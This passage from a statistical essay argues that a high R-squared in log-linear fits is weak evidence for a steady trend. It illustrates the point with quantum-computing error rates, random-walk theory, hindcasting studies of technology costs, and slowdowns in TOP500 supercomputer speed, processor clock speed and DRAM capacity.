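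Semiconductors have the highest R-squared for all three measures in which they appear, and each of those fits uses three points. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* points this out for T1. If there were no trend and the errors were independent and normal, three points would give an R-squared of at least 0.954 about 14 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the yearly change in semiconductor T1 runs from a fourfold fall to a 21-fold rise.

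The definitions also vary. For neutral atoms, T1 usually reflects scattering of the laser light that traps the atom, not decay of the qubit itself. In the entanglement data, the error in preparing an entangled pair counts as equivalent to the error of a two-qubit gate. These choices allow comparison across platforms, but some of the scatter in the data then comes from differences in what the experiments measured.

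### High R-squared during an apparent slowdown

The entanglement errors are the most direct test of whether R-squared signals a slowdown, because Le Régent thought progress there was slowing. His evidence was that recent errors were above the fitted lines for ion traps, superconducting circuits and neutral atoms. R-squared was still high, at 0.952, 0.933 and 0.889 respectively, so it did not indicate the slowdown he inferred.

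The R-squared values are so high because the errors had fallen so far. Ion-trap errors halved about eleven times between 1998 and 2024, or once every 2.4 years. If the experiments were evenly spread over that period, an R-squared of 0.952 is compatible with a typical miss from the trend line of about 0.7 halvings, a factor of 1.6 or about twenty months of progress. A slowdown could last quite a while before it stood out from misses of that size.

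Le Régent also used the trends to estimate when each platform would reach 10,000 qubits and an entanglement error below 0.1 percent, thresholds he called somewhat arbitrary. He started from the best result and applied the fitted doubling or halving time. He warned that a high R-squared describes past data and doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue, and that progress might plateau, as entanglement error seemed to have done already, or accelerate after a breakthrough.

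Later results allow a check on both the projections and the apparent slowdown:

| Platform | R-squared | Best error in the review | Projected year for 0.1% | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion traps | 0.952 | 0.03% (2024) | 2024, already reached | 0.0084% (2025) |
| Superconducting circuits | 0.933 | 0.30% (2020) | 2024 | 0.07% (2025) |
| Neutral atoms | 0.889 | 0.20% (2023) | 2025 | 0.146% (2026) |

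Progress in ion traps does not seem to have slowed. In *Trapped-ion two-qubit gates with >99.99% fidelity without ground-state cooling*, Hughes, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) reported an error of 0.0084 percent, which they believed was the lowest on any type of quantum computer. They made the gate less sensitive to the ions' motion by gradually changing the frequency of the controlling field. At the fitted rate, reducing the error from 0.03 to 0.0084 percent would have taken more than four years, but it took about one.

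Superconducting circuits stayed close to the trend. *Above 99.9% Fidelity Single-Qubit Gates, Two-Qubit Gates, and Readout* (2025) reports a gate error of 0.07 percent on a two-qubit device, averaged over 40 hours. The error was 0.30 percent in 2020, so it halved every 2.4 years, slightly faster than the fitted 2.56 years. But the median error on the 72-gate processor from 2026 was 0.75 percent, still far above the target, so the projection held only for the best gates and not for typical gates on a larger chip.

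Neutral atoms are the hardest case to judge. Evered, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *High-fidelity entangling gates and nonlocal circuits with neutral atoms*, measured an error of 0.146 percent, or 0.059 percent after discarding runs in which an atom was lost. At the fitted rate, reducing the error from the first figure to the second would take three years. Jin, Seo and colleagues (October 2026), in *High-Fidelity Universal Quantum Gates in a Cryogenic Atom Array*, still cited a fidelity of 99.85 percent (an error of 0.15 percent) as the highest without such a correction. Without the correction, neutral atoms missed the 2025 projection.

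Whether progress slowed depends on the starting point. The review gives an error of 0.20 percent in 2023. A fall from there to 0.146 percent in April 2026 implies a halving time of five to seven years, much longer than the fitted 2.3 years. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fidelity of 99.5 percent, an error of 0.5 percent, for a leading gate from October 2023. A fall from that figure implies a halving time of about 1.4 years, which would mean progress sped up. The starting points may differ because the review combines two kinds of error.

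There is a physical reason to expect a slowdown at room temperature. Neutral-atom gates briefly excite atoms to high-energy Rydberg states, and Jin and colleagues say the best gates are approaching the limit set by the lifetime of these states. Their gate works inside a shield at 4 kelvin, where the states last longer. It had an error of 0.24 percent, mostly from the motion of the atoms, and their simulations suggest that better cooling and lasers could reduce this to 0.031 percent. Evered and colleagues expect more laser power and other improvements to reduce errors to between 0.05 and 0.1 percent at room temperature. These error budgets are more useful for forecasting the next few years than an R-squared of 0.889.

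The projections for qubit counts also depend on definitions. The review's table gives 2056 as the year ion traps will reach 10,000 qubits, but its text gives 2038. The table matches the data, since starting from 100 qubits in 2023 and doubling every 5.03 years gives 2056. The trend implies about 150 qubits by 2026. *A broadband, individually addressable 2D-3D photonic integrated circuit for trapped-ion qubit control* (2026) cites a 98-qubit machine, which would be below the trend if it is still the largest.

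Neutral-atom arrays were expected to reach 10,000 atoms in 2024. Wang and colleagues credit a Tsinghua University team with the first array above that size, in June 2026, with an average of 11,022 trapped atoms. The previous record was 6,100 atoms, set at Caltech. The review dates the Caltech array to 2024, which gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years, longer than the fitted 1.37 years. But the Caltech team published it in *Nature* in September 2025, and counting from that date gives a doubling time of under a year.

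The Tsinghua array may not qualify. Le Régent counts only systems in which researchers can read out individual atoms and control their internal states, and Wang and colleagues describe trapping and rearranging the atoms. Le Régent's projection for 2025 also required neutral atoms to meet both thresholds. The processor on which Evered and colleagues measured their 0.146 percent error held at most 442 atoms and had 17 sites for gates.

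## Why can growth without a fixed trend give an R-squared near one?

The calculations so far were for measurements that scatter around a fixed line, so a bad year has no effect on the next one. In a random walk with drift, a setback lasts because there is no fixed line to return to. A log-linear fit to such a series can still have an R-squared of 0.99.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

With $Y_t$ again standing for the logarithm of performance in year $t$, and $\mu$ for average yearly growth, the fixed-line model is

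$$Y_t = a + \mu t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is a temporary error. The random walk with drift is

$$Y_t = Y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y_t = Y_0 + \mu t + (n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_t)$$

where $n_t$ is that year's shock. The only difference is the last term. The fixed-line model contains this year's error alone, and the random walk contains the sum of every shock since the start.

Suppose a parts shortage leaves a machine's performance 20 percent below its usual path in year 5. Under the fixed-line model, performance grows faster than normal in year 6 and returns to that path. Under the random walk, it grows only at the normal rate, so it stays 20 percent below the path it would otherwise have followed.

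Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, show how forecasts can fail when a forecaster assumes a fixed trend for data whose trend behaves like a random walk. They fitted one line to the logarithm of US output per head for the 1950s and another for the 1960s, then extended both to the late 1980s. The two forecasts were not close to each other or to actual output in 1987, and their error bands were much too narrow. They think a random-walk trend approximates US output better than a fixed one, though no finite record can prove it.

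### High R-squared between unrelated series

Statisticians first met this problem when they compared two series. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009), a review of the subject, describes an early experiment in which the statistician Udny Yule shuffled packs of playing cards to get independent random numbers. The numbers were uncorrelated, but their running totals were often strongly correlated. A later example in the review relates the logarithm of US income to the logarithm of accumulated sunspots, with an R-squared of 0.82.

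Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this happens. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one on the other 100 times. The usual 5 percent test should have found a relationship in about five runs, but it found one in roughly three-quarters of them. They estimated that a t-ratio would have to exceed 11.2, instead of the usual 2, to count as significant.

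In a second set of simulations, they used up to five unrelated explanatory series and recorded the Durbin-Watson statistic. This is the sum of squared changes from one residual to the next, divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is about 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each residual is nearly the same as the one before.

| Explanatory series, all unrelated | Runs in which the test found a relationship | Average Durbin-Watson | Average R-squared (corrected for the number of series) |
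|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 1, using yearly changes instead of levels | 8% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

They were criticizing published economics, where they had seen an R-squared of 0.99 alongside a Durbin-Watson value of 0.093. They argued that strongly correlated residuals mean the equation is wrong, however high its R-squared. One of their examples was a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous spending for 1947 to 1962, which had a corrected R-squared of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in yearly changes.

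Granger and Newbold recommended using the changes in a series when its values are highly correlated from one period to the next, though they did not think this would work in every case. For a growth trend, the change in the logarithm is the yearly growth rate.

A longer record doesn't help. As Ventosa-Santaulària explains, the econometrician Peter Phillips later proved that the t-ratio between two independent random walks tends to grow with the square root of the sample length, while R-squared does not shrink towards zero. With enough data, the usual test is certain to find a relationship between the two walks, even though none exists.

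### Regressing a random walk on time

In a log-linear fit, the explanatory variable is time, which does not wander randomly, but the result is still misleading. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks without drift on time and got R-squared values around 0.44, whatever the length of the series. The usual tests for a trend were strongly biased towards finding one. The Cochrane-Orcutt method, a standard correction for correlated residuals, removed only part of the bias.

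The R-squared a forecaster should expect after a complete stall therefore depends on whether shocks to performance accumulate. If performance is flat apart from temporary scatter, R-squared over a ten-year window averages 0.11. If performance has no drift but its shocks accumulate, the average is about 0.44, and lengthening the window to thirty years would not lower it.

The reason length doesn't matter is that the residuals and the total variation grow at the same rate. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. After $t$ years, the expected squared distance of the walk from its starting point is $\sigma^2 t$, which averages $\sigma^2 T/2$ over a record of $T$ years. Measuring from the series' own mean instead of its starting point lowers this to $\sigma^2 T/6$. Letting the line tilt to the best slope removes a further $\sigma^2 T/10$ and leaves

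$$\frac{\sigma^2 T}{6} - \frac{\sigma^2 T}{10} = \frac{\sigma^2 T}{15}$$

All three quantities are proportional to $T$, so their ratios don't depend on the length of the record. Nelson and Kang also found that the residuals had only about 14 percent of the original series' variation. This would be compatible with an R-squared of 0.44, despite seeming too low, if they measured the original variation from the starting point, since 1/15 divided by 1/2 is 13 percent.

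(Dividing 1/15 by 1/6 suggests an R-squared of 0.6 instead of 0.44. The walks that wander furthest usually have the strongest apparent trends, and they dominate the two averages. R-squared gives every walk the same weight.)

The residuals are misleading too. In an earlier paper, *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, Nelson and Kang (1981) showed that a random walk's residuals from a fitted line appear to move in cycles, with a typical period of 0.83 times the length of the record. In a twenty-year record, that is a cycle of about 17 years. Fitting the line creates this cycle, which the random walk itself does not have.

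A slowdown is therefore hard to identify from the residuals, because the negative, positive, negative pattern that a stall leaves could also be one swing of a random walk. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that the Durbin-Watson statistic is valuable for judging whether a series is stationary, while standard F tests are poor at distinguishing a fixed trend from a random walk. But a low Durbin-Watson value shows only that successive residuals are strongly correlated, not whether a bend in the trend or a random walk is responsible.

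### Adding drift

Most technologies that forecasters study do improve, so a random walk with drift is more realistic. The derivation above needs only one more step to cover it.

A perfectly steady rise of $\mu$ a year for $T$ years has a variance of $\mu^2 T^2/12$. When growth is large compared with the shocks, this is nearly all the variation in the record. The fitted line absorbs the steady rise completely, so the residuals are the same as for a walk without drift, with an average square of $\sigma^2 T/15$. Therefore

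$$1 - R^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2 T/15}{\mu^2 T^2/12} = \frac{0.8\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2\,T}$$

Suppose performance grows by 0.4 a year in natural logarithms, a doubling time of about 21 months, and a typical yearly shock is 0.2. Over twenty years, $1 - R^2$ is about $0.8 \times 0.04 / (0.16 \times 20)$, or 0.01, so R-squared is about 0.99. Yet the shocks are independent, so earlier shocks don't help predict the next one, and the series has no tendency to return to any fixed line.

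The squared residuals grow in proportion to $T$, but the total variation grows with $T^2$, so R-squared rises. For the same reason, a stall takes longer to show up in R-squared when the record is long.

A simulation by Hisamatsu (2007), in *Nonsense Regressions in Econometrics, I(1) with drift vs. Trend Stationary*, supports the approximation. He paired a random walk whose drift was half the size of a typical shock with an independent series that rose steadily apart from some noise. The average corrected R-squared was 0.91 for 50 periods and 0.997 for 1,000, compared with 0.94 and 0.997 from the formula. Over the same range, the average Durbin-Watson statistic fell from 0.54 to 0.03, so the evidence against the fit grew much stronger even as R-squared rose.

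Phillips argued in later work, which Ventosa-Santaulària summarises, that a time trend is still a legitimate way to represent the path that a random walk happened to take. On this view, the 0.99 correctly describes twenty years of data. This is a reasonable defence of using the line to describe past growth, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because the next twenty years will have different shocks.

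### Forecasting 53 technologies from their own past

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the random walk on real costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household appliances and food, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. That selection uses the full record, which a forecaster in the past wouldn't have had, so the results may look slightly better than real forecasts would have.

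Their test, called hindcasting, works as follows:

1. Choose a past year and hide everything after it.
2. Calculate the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years.
3. Start from the latest cost, not from a fitted line, and extend that average change into the future.
4. Compare each forecast with what happened, and divide the error by the typical size of the technology's recent shocks.
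5. Move to the next year and repeat.

The fourth step lets them combine technologies that improve at very different rates. The data allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for twenty years ahead or less.

If shocks are independent and the forecaster has observed $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which is multiplied by the number of years in the forecast. With five past changes, the typical forecast error at twenty years should be about nine times the error at one year.

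The actual errors grew with the horizon in almost exactly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would imply. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a good year tends to be followed by another. They had to use one value for the strength of this correlation across all technologies, because most of the records were too short to estimate it for each one. The short records also made the standard tests for distinguishing a random walk from a fixed trend unreliable. They favor the random walk mainly because its forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a fixed line, especially at short horizons.

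Their forecast errors fell as they lengthened the estimation period from 4 to 16 years, as one would expect if growth rates were fairly stable. But at long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was statistically detectable only beyond eleven years, where they had less data.

### What a good fit leaves out

The table applies the formula for R-squared to the estimates that Farmer and Lafond published for five of the technologies, and adds the range of uncertainty for a forecast ten years ahead. A factor of 3 means the cost could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the central forecast to three times it (two standard deviations either way). Both calculations assume independent shocks.

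| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in log cost | Typical shock | Implied R-squared | Ten-year uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 5.5 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 12 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 15 |
| Polyvinyl chloride | 23 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 3.0 |

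The future cost of solar modules is easier to forecast than that of transistors, even though solar modules have the lowest R-squared in the table and transistors have the highest. R-squared is high for transistors because their shocks are small relative to an enormous fall in cost, but someone setting a budget cares about the absolute size of the shocks.

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the typical shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Putting this into the formula removes most of the difference in R-squared between fast and slow technologies. Over twenty years, R-squared would be about 0.95 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year and 0.97 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5. An R-squared above 0.9 is therefore roughly what any improving technology would get from a twenty-year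 random walk, so it is very weak evidence for a fixed trend.

Trusting the fit too much makes forecasts overconfident. In the earlier example, where R-squared is 0.99 after twenty years, a forecaster who believes in the fixed line would treat the small residuals as the main source of error and expect a forecast ten years ahead to be within a factor of about 1.9. If the series is really a random walk, the correct factor is about 4.7.

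Farmer and Lafond forecast solar module prices using 33 yearly changes, ending at $0.82 per watt in 2013, and projected a fall of about 10 percent a year. Their parameters imply a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030 (in 2013 dollars), with a 95 percent range from roughly 2 cents to $1.18. They estimated a chance of about 5 percent that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. That chance would be about 1 percent if the shocks were independent, and less than one in a hundred thousand if the forecast used a fixed line fitted to the same kind of record.

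Random shocks can also make progress appear to stall. With solar's average improvement and typical shock, and no correlation between years, there is about a 7 percent chance that the price after five years will be no lower than the starting price. Thirty years contain six separate five-year periods, so the chance that at least one shows no net progress is about one in three. This calculation keeps the long-run growth rate constant, so a forecaster who announced a slowdown after every five years without net progress would sometimes be wrong.

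### Judging growth laws by their forecasts

Forecast errors are a better test if R-squared can't identify the right model. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used them to compare six proposed laws on cost and production records for 62 technologies. The six were Moore's law, applied here to cost; Wright's law, the experience curve in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production; a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag; a law based on yearly production; and two combinations.

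Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to the data available at a past date, forecast the later costs and repeated this for every possible date. One model, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combines Moore's and Wright's laws, so its R-squared on past data can never be lower than that of either law alone. It fitted the past well, but its forecasts had such large and inconsistent errors that the researchers removed it from the comparison and attributed the failure to overfitting. Production usually grows exponentially, so Moore's and Wright's laws are as hard to separate as time and effort were for Magee and colleagues.

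The remaining five performed about equally well, judging by 37,745 forecast errors, with Wright's law first and Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error in the logarithm started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. If the logarithms are base 10, as in the chart of errors, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

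Nagy and colleagues based their forecasts on the fitted line rather than the latest cost. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, so the last data points were above the line. The forecast for the next year therefore dropped sharply, reversing the whole increase at once. They noted that industry experts expected the increase to be short-lived, and they preferred the fitted line partly because it gave more stable errors. A random-walk forecast would have started from the higher cost and treated the increase as permanent. The two forecasts differ on whether the increase lasts, even though they come from the same data with the same R-squared.

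## What did R-squared show during known slowdowns?

Supercomputers, processor clock speeds and memory chips have all had well-documented slowdowns. The published accounts give growth rates and break dates but not R-squared, so the R-squared values for these cases are new calculations. Most of these calculations assume perfectly smooth growth before and after the break. Scatter in real measurements would lower the values somewhat.

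### The slowest machine on the TOP500

The TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers every June and November by their speed on Linpack, a test of solving a large system of linear equations. The usual units are the petaflop, a million billion calculations per second, and the exaflop, a thousand petaflops. The speed of the 500th machine, the minimum needed to get onto the list, is a good measure of progress because one giant new machine hardly affects it.

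The speed of the last machine on the TOP500 list grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55 percent a year afterwards, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) for June. Its doubling time therefore rose from 13 months to 19. The June *Highlights* said the last machine had lagged behind the historical trend for five years and now appeared to be on a different path. The November *Highlights* (2014) said it was "clearly" on a different path.

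To estimate R-squared for a single line through 1994 to 2014, first convert the growth rates to doublings per year. They are 0.926 before the break and 0.632 after it, a drop of 0.294. The break comes 14 years into a 20-year record, so $c = 0.7$. With $\Delta$ as the drop and $T$ as the length of the record, the expression for a noise-free series with one kink gives an average squared residual of

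$$\frac{\Delta^2\,T^2\,c^3(1-c)^3}{3} = \frac{0.294^2 \times 20^2 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^3}{3} \approx 0.107$$

The entry speed doubled nearly 17 times, so the variance of the whole series is large, at 24.9. R-squared is therefore 1 − 0.107/24.9, or 0.996, even though the last machine was about 3.4 times slower than the old trend predicted.

If growth had continued at 55 percent a year, R-squared would never have fallen below 0.991, however long the editors waited. With noise-free data, fitting only the latest ten years would have given the same minimum, and R-squared would have returned to 1 by 2018.

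The Next Platform (2019) reported that Erich Strohmaier, who co-authors the list, blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. Dennard scaling meant that chipmakers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power. It failed between about 2005 and 2007, when transistors became so small that leaking current overheated the chips. Many of the machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. Strohmaier argued that when new machines offered less extra speed for the money, these companies delayed their purchases or bought smaller systems.

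Some people at first blamed the recession that began in 2007, but the slower growth outlasted it. There were other explanations too. Hays (2014) reported for the news agency UPI that some experts thought Linpack was an outdated test. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested that some buyers were delaying spending until exaflop machines arrived, though it attributed the decline since 2008 mainly to Dennard scaling.

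### A second slowdown at the bottom of the list

Growth in the entry speed has since slowed much more. TOP500 (2020) gave the entry speed as 1.23 petaflops in June 2020 and 1.32 that November, and described a "flattening performance growth curve". In June 2026 it was 2.66 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Since June 2020 it has grown about 14 percent a year, a rate at which it takes more than five years to double.

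The date of this second break is less certain. Strohmaier said in June 2019 that growth had been very stable before and after the 2008 break, so it is reasonable to approximate growth as 55 percent a year until June 2019 and 14 percent afterwards, as the table does.

| June of | Current growth rate | Times slower than the 1994–2008 trend | R-squared since 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 90% | 1 | 1.000 |
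| 2010 | 55% | 1.5 | 0.9995 |
| 2014 | 55% | 3.4 | 0.996 |
| 2019 | 55% | 9 | 0.992 |
| 2026 | 14% | about 340 | 0.970 |

A single line fitted to the data from 1994 to 2026 still has an R-squared of 0.970, even though growth slowed twice in that period. A forecaster would usually accept that as an excellent fit, but the line's growth rate is 62 percent a year and the actual rate is now less than a quarter of that.

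R-squared rises again when the fit starts after both breaks. A log-linear fit to seven published entry speeds between June 2020 and November 2026 has an R-squared of 0.996. This value includes the scatter in the published figures, and it equals the noise-free value for 1994 to 2014, when the fitted line rose by 82 percent a year.

Even a curve that allows for slower growth can overestimate performance. Konyukhov and Moskovsky (2025), in *Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing*, fitted one to the entry speeds from June 2013 to November 2022, and its predictions for the next three lists were 15, 16 and 18 percent too high. Their formula gives about 3.29 petaflops for November 2026, again about 15 percent above the actual figure of 2.857 reported in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The error has stayed about the same size because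 their curve already bends downwards.

The 14 percent does not show how fast computer hardware is improving now. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever by a wide margin. Konyukhov and Moskovsky put the usual number in the 2000s at more than 150. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organisers' view that technological progress has not slowed and that AI data centres are taking the chips and memory. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

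Many operators also never submit their machines. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* gives China's national laboratories as an example. The entry speed therefore depends on who buys supercomputers and who reports them, as well as on how fast hardware improves. Neither R-squared nor the growth rate can separate these causes.

### The list's total performance

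The combined speed of all 500 machines kept to its old trend for five years longer than the entry speed did. Strohmaier's explanation was that the largest machines dominate the total, and government laboratories buy most of them. These laboratories have fairly stable budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a larger machine. By 2013 they could no longer buy machines large enough to make up for slower chips.

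The Register's *Top500* (2013) gives totals of 123 petaflops for June 2012 and 223 for June 2013, a rise of 81 percent. It projected that the total would reach an exaflop in about two years at that pace. But over the next year the total rose only 23 percent, to 274 petaflops in June 2014. Interpolating between the 2013 and 2020 figures suggests that it reached an exaflop around the beginning of 2018.

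Observers noticed this break quickly. The total was 308 petaflops in November 2014, and eWeek reported that the organisers saw a "noticeable slowdown" compared with the long-term trend. If the total had grown by 81 percent a year since 1994, R-squared would still have been 0.9996 at that point. (The 81 percent covers only the last year before the break, so this is a rough reconstruction.)

Growth soon recovered from 23 percent, but not to the old rate. The total was 18.73 exaflops in June 2026, which implies average growth of about 41 percent a year since June 2013. These rates give an R-squared of 0.986 for the whole period since 1994, and the total is about 1/27 of what the old trend would predict.

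The cause of the slowdown was less clear at the time than Strohmaier's later account suggests. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, wrote that there was "no definitive cause". He thought the slowing of Moore's law was one factor and limited electricity another. A computing centre that reaches its power limit has to expand its building, wait for more efficient machines or move work elsewhere. Owners were also keeping their machines for longer.

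From June 2020 to June 2026, the total grew by about 43 percent a year, slightly faster than from 2013 to 2020, while growth in the entry speed dropped to 14 percent. Some reports have confused the two measures. The Register's *Supercomputing speed growth hits 'historical low' in new TOP500 list* applied the rates of 90 and 55 percent to supercomputers in general, even though the totals in the same article imply growth of about 20 percent a year.

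### Processor clock speed

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose exponentially until 2004 and then stopped doing so. Rieber shows this in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* with a chart from a 2011 report by Fuller and Millett. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, attribute the stall to limits on power and heat after Dennard scaling ended.

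The dates alone are enough to estimate R-squared for a complete stall. Suppose clock speed grew from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 until 2004, then stayed completely flat. R-squared would have fallen to 0.99 in 2010 and 0.95 in 2017. In 2026, after 22 years without progress, it would still be 0.88.

Because the delay is proportional to the length of the earlier rise, R-squared would fall to 0.95 in 2012 on a chart that begins in 1984, five years earlier than on the longer chart. This assumes that clock speeds did not rise after 2004, which is slightly too strong. The Next Platform reported in 2019 that few processors ran much above 3.5 gigahertz, but that the upper limit was about 5. Slow growth after 2004 would make R-squared fall even later.

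Forecasters continued to extrapolate the old trend after it had ended. Rieber notes that Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* included an exponential trend line for clock speed up to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap. Actual clock speeds were far below that line.

Computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip, so each chip could do more work in parallel. Coyle and Hampton compared benchmark scores from 1998 to 2023 and found that single-task speed began improving more slowly around 2005. Throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time, kept improving at about the old rate until around 2015.

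The 2015 date is approximate, because Coyle and Hampton chose their break dates before fitting the data. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended by then, and 2015 to make the periods roughly equal in length. Their results show that growth differed between the periods, but not exactly when it changed. Even so, someone who took clock speed as a measure of all computing would have announced a general slowdown about ten years too early.

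### Memory chips

Rieber describes the capacity per dollar of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, as growing almost precisely exponentially for many years before the growth slowed. The accompanying growth rates, from a 2011 textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, are for capacity per chip, not per dollar.

For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip every three years. From 1998, capacity doubled only every two years because the chips had become harder to make, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Annual growth therefore fell from 59 percent to 41 percent and then to 19 percent.

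A single line fitted from 1978 to 2006 would have an R-squared of 0.998. Extending it to 2010, to include the second slowdown, lowers R-squared only to 0.993. By 2010 the doubling time had risen from 18 months to four years, and chips held one-eighth as much as the original trend would have predicted. The shortfall after both slowdowns was larger than the supercomputers' shortfall in 2014, yet R-squared was almost the same.

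Progress in hard drives slowed for a different reason. The cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat. Rieber writes that some companies struggled to offer services at the low prices they had expected. Three flat years after 30 years of steady improvement would lower R-squared only to 0.998, so these companies had serious budget problems long before R-squared could have shown the slowdown. No method could have predicted the flood from earlier price data.

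### Intel chip density: pauses that ended

Transistor density on Intel chips is a harder case, because its growth seems to have paused several times and then resumed. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, early ones from Fairchild Semiconductor and later ones from Intel. They measured transistors per square millimetre instead of per chip, because manufacturers can also add transistors by making a chip larger.

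The first fit used two exponential trends, with chip density doubling every 17 months until about 1973 and every 33 months afterwards. If the data followed these trends exactly, a single exponential fitted to all of it would have an R-squared of 0.98. But the two-part fit had strongly correlated residuals, and all the chips since 1999 were denser than it predicted.

Burg and Ausubel found that a series of S-curves matched the data better. They describe six periods in which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. A lower score is better.

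| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Two exponential trends | −26 |
| Two S-curves | −40 |
| Six S-curves | −46 |

They did not calculate R-squared, because they considered it inappropriate for nonlinear models. But we can estimate what a log-linear fit would have shown by simplifying their description to six identical cycles, in which density rises tenfold over six years and then stays flat for three. Together the cycles last 54 years, as long as the period from 1959 to 2013. A log-linear fit to all 54 years has an R-squared of 0.997, even though density is flat for a third of the time.

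R-squared even rises slightly during the last pause, from 0.9966 at the end of the sixth burst to 0.9970 three years later, although density does not change. Density rises above its long-run trend during a burst and returns to the trend during the pause that follows, which improves the fit.

This seems to favour R-squared, which would not have raised a false alarm during the pauses, whereas a three-year growth rate would have dropped to zero in each one. On Burg and Ausubel's dates, the third burst was mostly complete by 1984 and the fourth did not begin until about 1988. A forecaster who concluded between those dates that miniaturisation had ended would have missed a further increase of more than 3,000-fold by 2013.

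However, R-squared gave no false alarm only because it hardly responds to a three-year stop. It would have changed just as little over the first three years of a permanent one. Measuring growth over a full cycle works better. In the simplified version, density rises tenfold over any nine years, so the nine-year growth rate stays constant through the pauses but would fall if the next burst didn't come.

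The evidence for six separate bursts is not conclusive. Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and they kept only the densest chip each year, which tends to produce steps. Singh and colleagues warned that accumulated random shocks can also create temporary S-curves. The correlated residuals could come from real bursts or random shocks.

### How much later R-squared moved

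The table compares the four slowdowns, using records that start in 1994 for supercomputers, 1971 for clock speed and 1978 for memory. The third column shows by when a published source had clearly identified each slowdown, so some observers may have noticed it earlier.

| Measure | First break | Slowdown documented | R-squared at about that time | Years from first break until R-squared fell to 0.99 |
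|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 entry speed | 2008 | 2014 | 0.996 | about 12.5 |
| TOP500 total | 2013 | 2014 | 0.9996 | about 9.5 |
| Clock speed | 2004 | 2011 | 0.986 | 6 |
| DRAM capacity per chip | 1998 | 2011 | 0.993 | more than 12 |

With smooth data, growth over the latest three years equals the new rate once three years have passed since a break. This measure would have shown the full change three years before R-squared fell to 0.99 for clock speed, and six to ten years before for the others. R-squared did especially poorly on the entry speed, where it would never have fallen to 0.99 without the second slowdown. The 0.99 threshold is also generous to R-squared. With a threshold of 0.95, it would have signaled a slowdown by the end of the record only for clock speed.

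Recent growth is less reliable with real data. The total performance of the TOP500 rose by 25 percent in the six months to June 2026, and more than half of the increase came from one new machine, LineShine in Shenzhen. Over the next six months, the total rose by 4.4 percent. Growth in the year after the 2013 break was 23 percent, well below the average of 41 percent that followed, so a forecaster who relied on that year alone would have correctly concluded that growth had slowed but overestimated the slowdown. The entry speed had grown more slowly for over five years before the editors called the change clear.

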